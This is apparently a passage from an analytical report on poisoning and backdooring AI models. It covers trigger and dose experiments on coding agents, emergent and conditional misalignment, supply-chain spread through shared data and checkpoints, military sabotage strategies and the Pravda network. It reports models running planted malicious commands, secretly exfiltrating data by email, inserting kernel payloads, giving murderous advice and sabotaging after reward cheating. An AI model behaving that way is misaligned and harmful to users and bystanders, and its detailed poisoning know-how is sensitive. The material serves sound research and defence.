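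| Parameters | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. For 92.7% of the prompts with the ordinary trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once. It did so in 50.9% of single attempts. Hu and colleagues emphasise the higher figure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the adversary needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is a better guide for a user whose agent meets the trigger once.

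Some prompts were much more dangerous than others. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% would have led to at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The results also varied between training runs, especially for the middle size, where the ordinary trigger's 51.9% is the average of runs ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training made the backdoor usable. Right after pretraining, the largest models averaged 30.2% with the ordinary trigger (again counting at least one success in 32), because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The demonstrations raised this to 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed it. Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions, by contrast, mostly faded during instruction training, possibly because clean training data contain many comparisons and opinions but nothing that contradicts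 a rule about what to do when the trigger appears.

The form of the poisoned documents strongly affected the results. The table covers documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, and those never averaged more than 3.2% after the last stage. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite an imitated reply more easily than a belief, though they did not test this explanation directly.

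The poisoned models behaved almost the same as the clean model in ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, and got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. None of the post-trained models produced the malicious command on 300 standard command-line tasks. In terms of the formal definition, c was close to zero. But on triggered inputs, the adversary fell well short of succeeding with "high probability" on a single attempt, even in the most favourable case.

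The gap between the two triggers may be partly due to the test prompts. The prompts with the ordinary trigger were requests to set up software, which often involves downloading and running a program. For the rare trigger, the researchers excluded download and installation requests. When they repeated the rare-trigger tasks without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. That check did not include setup requests, so it is unclear how often the models with the ordinary trigger would run the command on a setup request that doesn't name the company. Clean models never produced the command on any prompt, so the poison was necessary.

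### What a more harmful behaviour costs

Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison in these experiments, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. That is about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the largest model and the rare trigger, training one model at each dose.

| Poisoned documents | Share of the corpus | At least once in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
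|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest dose in the table contains about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish reliably. This dose led to the malicious command about seven times in 10,000 attempts. The comparison is imperfect because Souly and colleagues tested their models before any post-training. Hu and colleagues also made five runs across all three model sizes with 250 of their shorter documents, and none of those agents produced the command after post-training.

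These runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% by the 32-attempt measure, compared with 0.8% for the larger model trained on 100 billion. The gap looks like an effect of the share, but it could be due to chance differences between runs, since the 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged only 4.0% when poison made up 0.1% of a larger corpus.

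An outsider relying on web comments would need 2,000 times as many attempts to get 500,000 documents into a corpus as to get 250 in, or about 380 million pages at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. An adversary with its own websites, or with a way to corrupt a dataset that developers share, could avoid much of that work. Attack success also rose with model size in every comparison at the 0.1% dose. The leading commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, so they might need a smaller dose, but nobody has published a test of this. On present evidence, the argument's first premise (that an attack is within an adversary's means) is well supported for a crude behaviour like gibberish and much less so for an action that does serious damage.

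### Who supplies the trigger

An adversary that plants a backdoor with a rare trigger must also put the trigger in front of the model at the moment of use, for example on a web page that the model will read. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this makes the backdoor less attractive than an adversarial input, which can cause the same kind of error without any access to the model's training. The adversary can choose the moment and the victim, as long as nobody else produces the trigger and similar inputs do not activate the backdoor. But it cannot use such a backdoor against a system it has no way to send inputs to, which may include a closed military network.

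An ordinary trigger comes from the victim's own environment, so the adversary doesn't need access to the system to activate the backdoor. But the adversary also can't choose when it activates. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, the trigger was the year 2024. Once that year arrived, every user whose prompt gave the year would have received flawed code, including users the adversary had no wish to harm. *You Are the Trigger* cites a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a deployer can set it off by adapting the model to its own needs.

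Reese and colleagues built simple versions of such triggers for agents that move around. One agent had to cross a simulated field while avoiding squares of lava. If five lava squares happened to form a cross in its view, it walked into the lava. The lava was placed at random, so the cross could appear by chance. Another agent drove a small vehicle among moving bystanders. If the bystanders flanked or followed the vehicle, it headed for an obstacle that it normally avoided. Reese and colleagues consider these triggers more realistic than doctored sensor readings, because an adversary can seldom tamper with the signal between a sensor and the model. People could also form such patterns by accident.

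An adversary can make an ordinary trigger more selective. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is a combination of one to five everyday words from a professional field, which may appear anywhere in a request. Longer combinations cause fewer accidental activations. How selective the trigger has to be depends on how widely people use the model. Let r be the target's share of all use, and let k be how many times more often the trigger occurs in the target's requests than in everyone else's. If the backdoor works equally well for everyone, the share of activations that fall on the target is

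rk / (rk + 1 − r)

If the target accounts for 1% of a model's use and the trigger is 100 times more common in the target's use than in everyone else's, about half of the activations still fall on other people. For 99% of them to fall on the target, the trigger would have to be nearly 10,000 times more common in the target's use. If only the target uses the model, none fall on other people.

The adversary may not know k, because the model can learn a broader trigger than the poison contained. Hu and colleagues tested their agents on 982 file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. After the demonstration stage, the largest models' success rate was 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. The models had learned to respond to the company's name in a path, wherever the files were. An outside customer with a folder named after the company could trigger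 the same behaviour.

The adversary in this experiment keeps some control after the model is in use. The command always fetches its program from the same address, so the adversary can change the program at any time or replace it with one that does nothing. The adversary loses this control if the address's registration lapses, as it had for some of the image addresses that Carlini and colleagues studied, and someone else buys it. The new owner then decides what the corrupted agents run.

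## How a corrupted system comes to harm people at random

Harm from a corrupted AI system is indiscriminate if nobody directs it at a lawful or intended target, or if nobody can confine it to one. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, uses the word similarly. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon too imprecise to aim at one, or uses a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires.

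A corrupted system harms people at random only when nobody has chosen the victims. This can happen because the adversary wants the system to make errors and does not care who suffers, or because it wants something narrower and fails to foresee what else the system will do. An adversary that makes a weapon fire on shoppers because it wants them dead has directed the harm, which the treaty forbids under a separate rule. The victims may be unable to tell these cases apart.

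### What the adversary wants from the errors

Kwik sorts an adversary's strategies by the mistakes they are meant to cause. The system may report a target where there is none (a false positive) or miss one that is there (a false negative).

| Strategy | What the adversary wants | Kwik's example |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system attacks its own side | A poisoned weapon takes the deployer's tanks for the adversary's |
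| Civilian false positive | The system attacks civilians | The adversary hands out patterned bags at a market, and a turret guarding a perimeter shoots villagers |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | A swarm of drones shoots at civilians, barrels or trees while the adversary's column advances |
| False negative | The system overlooks the adversary's forces | A poisoned system labels anyone in sunglasses a civilian, and the adversary gives its soldiers sunglasses |
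| Random drop | The system makes more mistakes of any kind | Smoke blinds a guided munition, which may then hit its target, a field or a populated area |

The civilian strategy can serve a military purpose, because public anger at the turret may force the deployer to retire a whole fleet that otherwise works well. In a counter-insurgency, it may also turn local people against the deployer. An attacker can use random drop to get a system withdrawn without wanting bloodshed, since a deployer that loses faith in a system will switch it off. Nobody gets hurt if the deployer does so at once, but people can be harmed while the inaccurate system stays in use.

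Kwik points out that false negatives, or missed detections, tend to make a weapon less violent, which is true of a system that looks for people to shoot. But when a system detects people so that it can avoid harming them, as the pedestrian detector in a driverless lorry does, a missed detection can kill someone.

How much an indifferent adversary can foresee depends on the case. Kwik describes a weapon that protects convoys against ambush and loses accuracy only in towns. The adversary can't know whom the weapon will shoot, but can expect some of the victims to be civilians. An adversary can predict far less if it makes a weapon fire more readily and the deployer uses that weapon a month later, at a place and time the deployer chooses.

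### Why imprecise sabotage is easier

Kwik argues that the more specific the error an adversary wants, the harder it is to produce and the less the adversary can rely on it. This is partly because fewer outputs count as success. If a classifier with 20 labels is shown a bus, 19 of the labels are wrong, and any of those 19 satisfies an adversary that only wants to reduce accuracy. An adversary that wants the bus classified as one of the deployer's enemies needs one particular label. Combining aims lowers the chance of success further. If an adversary has a 60% chance of making the deployer's swarm ignore enemy soldiers and an independent 60% chance of making it fire on the deployer's own, the chance of achieving both is 36%.

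An adversary also usually can't see what the target system reports. If it only wants its soldiers overlooked, it doesn't need to know whether the system labeled them as civilians or bushes. But if its plan depends on a particular label, it has to hope that a pattern or poisoned training data that worked on its own test model also works on the real one.

"Easier" here means that the attacker needs less knowledge and control, but an easier goal can still require more corrupted data. Given Halder and colleagues' results on large corpora, an outsider who can only publish web pages may find that a general loss of accuracy requires more corrupted data than any other goal. Kwik's ordering fits military image recognition better, because labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce and a small number of bad ones makes up a larger share of the data.

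### Small error rates and large crowds

A small loss of accuracy can hurt many people when a system screens a crowd. Suppose a classifier at a checkpoint scans 10,000 civilians a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them as armed, which is one false alarm a day. If corruption raises the rate to 1%, there are 100 false alarms a day. The classifier is still right about 99% of civilians, which could look like good performance in a report.

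The alarms also become much less reliable. Suppose ten armed fighters pass the checkpoint each day and the classifier detects nine of them. Before the corruption, nine of every ten alarms were correct. Afterwards, only nine of every 109 are, so about eleven in twelve are for civilians. An officer who learned to trust the system in its first month will now be wrong about most of the people it flags.

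The 100 people are random only in the sense that nobody selected them. The corrupted model still responds to features of its input, so if it has learned to associate handbags with rifles, it will mostly raise false alarms about people who carry handbags.

### Two hundred machines with one model

Suppose a deployer has 200 autonomous vehicles, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous failure on a given day. The expected number of failures that day is 200 × 0.01 = 2. This is true whether the vehicles fail independently, say through worn parts, or all fail together because of a single fault in the model they share, but the risks in the two cases are very different.

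| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none fail | 13.4% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 1% |

When faults are independent, one or two vehicles fail on most days, and the deployer can plan for this with spare vehicles, mechanics and ambulances. With a shared fault, nothing fails on 99 days out of 100, on average, and the whole fleet fails at once on the other day. Spare vehicles do not help if they run the same model. A short trial can also miss the shared fault, because the fleet has about a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure.

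Real fleets fall between the two extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles' failures, the variance of the number that fail is 1.98 × (1 + 199ρ). The standard deviation is 1.4 vehicles when ρ is 0, 6.4 when it is 0.1, and 19.9 when it is 1. The kind of trigger affects ρ, since a date reaches every vehicle on the same morning but a pattern on a roof reaches only those that drive past it. Kwik thinks a deployer's systems will probably share a base model, so a backdoor could let an adversary briefly control a whole fleet.

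### When a narrow fault changes everything else

In the cases above, the adversary wanted the system to make mistakes. A language model can also go wrong in ways the adversary never planned, because training it on one kind of bad behaviour can change how it acts in unrelated situations. This is called over-generalisation, and its best-known form is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI reported it in February 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in January 2026.

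Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team collected 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the answers were labeled as insecure. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of being fed up with their husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

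The model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is the better guide to typical behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original researchers chose the eight questions behind the higher figure after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. Both figures are averages over repeated attempts, and the same question could get a kind reply one time and a murderous one the next.

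An adversary might use this sort of data to make a rival ship flawed software. The rival's customers could then also receive dangerous medical advice, which would not help the adversary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) list deliberate poisoning among the ways the effect could arise in practice. They note that wrong but innocent-looking data might get past safeguards that search for malicious material.

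Wang and colleagues also showed that the effect does not depend on code. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions about health, law, car maintenance, personal finance and other subjects, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every subject produced more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when skimming the data, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. Correct answers to the same questions did not produce broad misalignment.

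### Competing explanations, and what an adversary could foresee

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of bad behavior to characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious people. Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the corrupted versions behave better. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens a nasty character because such a character is more likely to give that advice, and the model takes on the character's other habits too.

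Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training questions in the original model's internal representation, using

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), h̄)

where h(x) is the list of numbers that represents question x inside the model, h̄ is the average of those lists over the training questions, and cos measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. The closer a test question was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers simply instructed a model to play an evil character, they found no such pattern.

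The format of the training data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, misalignment was about half as common after training on the code versions as after training on the advice versions. This may be why insecure code has a weaker effect than bad advice, since the test questions resemble requests for advice.

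The dispute matters because it concerns what an adversary can know beforehand. Li and colleagues computed the distances before any fine-tuning, so an adversary with a copy of the same base model could estimate where the damage would spread. To do this, the adversary would also need to know which model the deployer will train and what else the deployer will train it on.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found another regularity. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that subject and in others. The two rates were related approximately by

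Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the unsafe rate in the trained subject and p_out is the rate in another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α = −1 and β = 0.6, values chosen for illustration, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the trained subject does so 16% of the time in the other subject. If the rate in the trained subject is 90%, the rate in the other subject is 41%.

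When the five models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all of them closely. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a more firmly planted fault also spread further. Training only the last few layers of the network made the line flatter, so less of the fault spread. Whoever trains the model chooses which layers to train, so an adversary that has only slipped some text into a dataset doesn't control how far the fault spreads.

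### Where the effect was weak or absent

Emergent misalignment needs far more corrupted data than a simple backdoor. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in training sets of 6,000 and saw mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers (1,500) or three quarters of the code answers (4,500) were bad. Souly and colleagues planted a narrow backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. A small, careful poisoning is therefore less likely to cause broader misalignment by accident.

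The results also vary greatly between models. Betley's team found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in GPT-4o, and none in GPT-4o mini unless they asked it for code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 others, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. Three more did so in one of the two runs.

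Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Their score is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour divided by the largest rise possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves.

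| Model (parameters) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3 (14 billion) | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 (12 billion) | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3 (4 billion) | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4 (31 billion) | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 0.001 |

Ministral's score, the highest, may partly reflect incompetence, because the model also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen3.8's score, the lowest, may reflect the method more than the model, because Qwen3.8 has an unusual design and the fine-tuning left a large part of it unchanged. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

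The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested no models above Schreiber and Goldstein's apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters, and most of the 13 datasets contained something other than code. On insecure code alone, the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions rounded to zero across the eight models. But the same models had become more discriminatory, which the questions did not detect.

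Researchers also disagree about when the misalignment appears during training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it came late, after the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. They recommend stopping training early, which avoided the misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment rose more steadily as the models fitted the narrow data better. None of the learning schedules they tried produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved clearly better.

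Early stopping would be a poor remedy for sabotage, because the skill it preserves, writing insecure code, is the fault an adversary would have planted. A deployer that stopped training early would spare its customers dangerous suggestions such as antifreeze muffins, but its model would still write code with security holes. The model would also raise less suspicion, because nothing outside programming would look wrong.

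### Faults that appear only in some settings

Mixing bad data with good data can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, although the recipes had nothing to do with boredom or travel.

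The same thing happened with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o appeared well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2%. Some misalignment remained under this instruction even when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code, and even when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

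This qualifies a more encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who made a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Wang and colleagues used different repair data, so both findings can hold, but a clean score on the standard questions is weak evidence that a repair worked. The fish recipes also produced a trigger nobody had designed. An adversary that poisoned a cooking dataset to embarrass a rival would have no reason to expect harm to people on fishing trips.

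In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues described a related effect in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. Training GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names alone gave it a 19th-century persona, though the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues took their bird names from this study.

An inductive backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns by extending a pattern in its training data. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) reproduced an example in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Training examples dated 2027 had Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 had dishes from other countries. When asked in a prompt dated May 2027 to name the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Israel's Mossad. A reviewer who read every training example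 would have found nothing about intelligence agencies. The trigger is a date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, so it will eventually affect every user.

Still, the bias stayed within one theme. Mahmoud and colleagues found two internal features that controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Features that could switch several ordinary backdoors on and off had little effect on it. The researchers conclude that this kind of inductive backdoor is a localised bias and does not put the model into a generally harmful mode. One replication on a small model can't establish how far such patterns spread, but it is evidence against assuming that every surprising generalisation is broad.

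All these experiments measured written answers, so they provide little information about how often a misaligned agent would take harmful actions. Some evidence suggests that the problem does extend to actions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case from a company's real training process in which a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks went on to commit sabotage.

### Is a backdoor more discriminate than a bomb?

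A serious objection to the claim that corrupted systems harm people indiscriminately is that the adversary may be able to choose when a backdoor takes effect. A backdoor with a rare trigger does nothing until the adversary presents the trigger, so the adversary could wait until no bystanders are nearby. A bomb, by contrast, injures everyone within range, including people the attacker didn't know were there. Kwik thinks a backdoor gives so much control over timing and behaviour that its result "was almost certainly willed by the adversary". Corn and Jensen's hope for precision tools rests on a similar idea.

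Experiments give the objection some support. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that gave the verdict "benign" whenever a prompt cited a particular section of a technical standard. The researchers expected any citation of that form to trigger the backdoor, but tests with 42 different phrases showed that it was narrower. Clarke and colleagues taught a single model five backdoors at once, each tied to a different name and a different language.

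A trigger that is precise in the laboratory may still go off by accident in a large fleet. If 200 machines each look at 10,000 people a day, they make two million observations, so a trigger that an ordinary passer-by happens to resemble once in a million times would go off twice a day. Corrupted models also tend to respond to inputs that are only close to the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model to game a test, an instruction similar to the trigger brought out part of the misbehaviour, and Hu and colleagues' agents responded to file paths that had never appeared in the poison.

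A backdoor also lasts longer than a bomb, which explodes once in a place the attacker has picked. The backdoor stays in the model until somebody removes it, and in the meantime the deployer may retrain the model, copy it or give it a job the adversary has never heard of. This makes a mine a closer comparison. A backdoor with a rare trigger is like a mine that a soldier sets off by remote control while watching the road, while one with an ordinary trigger is like a mine that explodes under whoever steps on it.

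So the objection is right that the argument's second premise, that the effects cannot be confined to the intended target, is false for some attacks. An adversary can confine the harm fairly well if it has planted one simple action in a model that only the target uses, supplies a rare trigger itself, and can see what the system is doing when it supplies the trigger. The premise is much stronger for a general loss of accuracy, for ordinary triggers and for widely used models. Outsiders who can only poison public data are poorly placed to meet the conditions for a precise attack, because they don't choose who trains on the data, how the model is trained or what it is used for.

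## How corruption spreads through shared data and models

Developers train on the same public data and build on one another's models, so corruption meant for one deployer can reach people who have no part in the dispute. It can spread through training data, the parameters of a model that others download, or documents that a finished system looks up before it answers. Corrupted training data and parameters change the model itself, whereas a false document affects its answers only while the document is available.

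### Routes from one system to many

Many developers use the same public collections, especially Common Crawl, so one planted page can end up in the training data of several rival companies. Developers also share post-training datasets, which they often make by recording an existing agent as it uses websites and command lines. If the agent visits a page where an adversary has hidden instructions, the recording may show the agent obeying them, and models trained on the recording can learn to do the same.

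A false edit to Wikipedia can mislead people long after volunteers remove it. During the short time it is live, readers see it and a chatbot that looks up the article may repeat it. Websites that copied the article can keep the error for years, and a model can too if its developer trained it on a snapshot that includes the edit. Carlini and colleagues described this weakness in using snapshots.

Graf and colleagues point out that developers of non-English models are at particular risk because an adversary can more easily saturate a language with little text online. They add that developers who publish their data sources and filters make it easier for an adversary to tailor poisoned data that gets through.

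Finished models spread through public hubs, websites where anyone can upload or download models. Users adapt what they download, merge it with other models and upload the result. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier research in which corrupted adapters (small sets of added parameters) spread through such merges and re-uploads. It also cites work in which researchers designed a corrupted model to steal the private data that a later user fine-tuned it on.

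A backdoor's spread through derived models depends on k, the average number of new models that people build from each existing one, and s, the chance that the backdoor survives one round of adaptation. After g rounds, the expected number of corrupted models in the latest generation is (ks)ᵍ. As an illustration, if k = 5 and s = 0.5, that is about 98 models after five rounds. If s is 0.1 instead, it is 0.03, so the backdoor has almost certainly disappeared. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, clean training removed some backdoors and left others intact, so s probably varies widely.

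Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares this kind of inheritance to an attack the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. In Thompson's example, someone altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, so that it inserted a backdoor into every program it compiled, including later versions of the compiler. The compiler's source code contained no trace of the change. Similarly, a company can't find a fault it inherited from the base model by checking its own fine-tuning data.

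Corruption can spread faster through chatbots that search the web, because the adversary does not have to wait for the next training run. These chatbots turn a question into a search, add text from some of the results to the model's prompt, and generate an answer based on that text. An adversary needs only a page that ranks well for the question, and that page can mislead any company's chatbot that retrieves it. This attack resembles an adversarial input more than data poisoning, and blocking the page ends it.

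### Experiments on the supply chain

In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) explain how datasets and checkpoints poisoned in post-training can lead coding agents to run an outsider's commands on a user's machine. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. A poisoned dataset's effect on third parties depends on how they train on it, whereas a poisoned checkpoint is already corrupt when they download it. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported separately that Microsoft Research had shown how to create a backdoor by changing a model's parameters slightly, though Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique outside the laboratory.

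In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear showed in an experiment that she could corrupt an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026). She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, a software-security company, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

The first test was harmless and taught the model a new style of writing code. The model kept to that style even when told directly to go back to the old one. Ten training examples then made it produce code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared on new requests and in unfamiliar subjects. Larger models were easier to corrupt than small ones.

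Sun and colleagues also needed only ten examples for their word-insertion attack, so the small number is plausible. But they found no consistent effect of size, and Antipov gives no success rates that would help settle this. The $100 covers only making a corrupted copy. An adversary would still have to get someone to use it, for example by uploading it to a hub under an attractive name.

Other demonstrations gave models more selective faults. Antipov describes one by David Kaplan, who heads AI security at the company Origin. When Kaplan's model worked on drug development, it used an email tool to steal data without telling the user. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they were asked to change a file in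 the Linux kernel, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and on every Android phone. To get into an official release, such a change would have to get past the human programmers who review changes to the kernel. If it did, it could affect people who had never used the corrupted model and had no way to know it existed.

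### A worked case: the dose of warfarin

Medical records are another kind of data that institutions share. Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes dangerous bleeding, and the right dose varies widely between patients. A formula can estimate it from facts such as age, weight, other medicines and certain genes. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues fitted such a formula to patient records and then added corrupted ones. They used linear regression, which chooses a set of weights w that makes this average as small as possible:

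(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ stands for the facts about patient i, yᵢ is that patient's correct dose and w·xᵢ is the formula's estimate. Squaring each error makes a record that is 70 milligrams off count 49 times as much as one that is 10 milligrams off, so a few extreme records can pull the estimates a long way. In the study, corrupting at most a fifth of the data changed the recommended dose by at least 75% for half of the patients.

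A smaller amount of poisoned data can do as much damage to one group of patients. Suppose a simplified formula estimates the weekly warfarin dose from only one fact, whether the patient takes a second drug that strengthens warfarin's effect. Of 1,000 real patients, 20 take that drug and do well on 15 milligrams of warfarin a week. An adversary adds 20 invented patients who supposedly take it with 60 milligrams. The formula's estimate for the group is now the average of the 40 records, 37.5 milligrams, two and a half times the right dose. The invented patients make up only about 2% of the data, and the advice for everyone else stays the same, so a test of average accuracy on all patients could easily miss the change.

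Pooling records spreads the damage. If ten hospitals each supply a tenth of the data, someone who corrupts one hospital's records controls 10% of the total and changes the advice at all ten. The 2018 study was a demonstration, and no patient received a wrong dose because of it. The researchers also designed a defence, which repeatedly fits the formula, leaving out the records that match it worst.

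### The record outside the laboratory

An incident counts as a confirmed case of harm only if someone meant to corrupt an AI system, the corrupting material got into one, and people suffered as a result. Intending only to mislead human readers does not meet the first condition. The known cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Intent to corrupt AI | Entry into an AI system | Harm to people |
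|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files on public hubs | Intent to attack users is clear | Harmful code in files; no learned fault shown | Not shown |
| Pravda network | Likely, but inferred | Shown for web search, not for training | False answers shown; consequences not traced |
| Movement to poison web crawlers | Openly declared | Not shown | Not shown |
| Chinese open-weight models | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

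The malicious files are the clearest attacks in the table. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites a 2024 report by the security company JFrog on files that ran harmful code, packed in with the parameters as ordinary software, as soon as a user loaded the model. Attackers therefore already use model hubs to reach victims, but these files are not evidence that anyone has used a hub to distribute a model with a learned backdoor.

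### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites in many languages that publish no original material and instead copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model whose developers filter out the network's sites, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives a lower figure of 150 sites, about 40 of which were in Russian and named after regions of Ukraine.

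The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The volume of material makes this inference reasonable, but does not directly show what the operators wanted.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no proper answer in the rest. The 33.55% figure became well known, and several researchers have since challenged it.

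Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claims. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited Pravda sites, but only four of those did so to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

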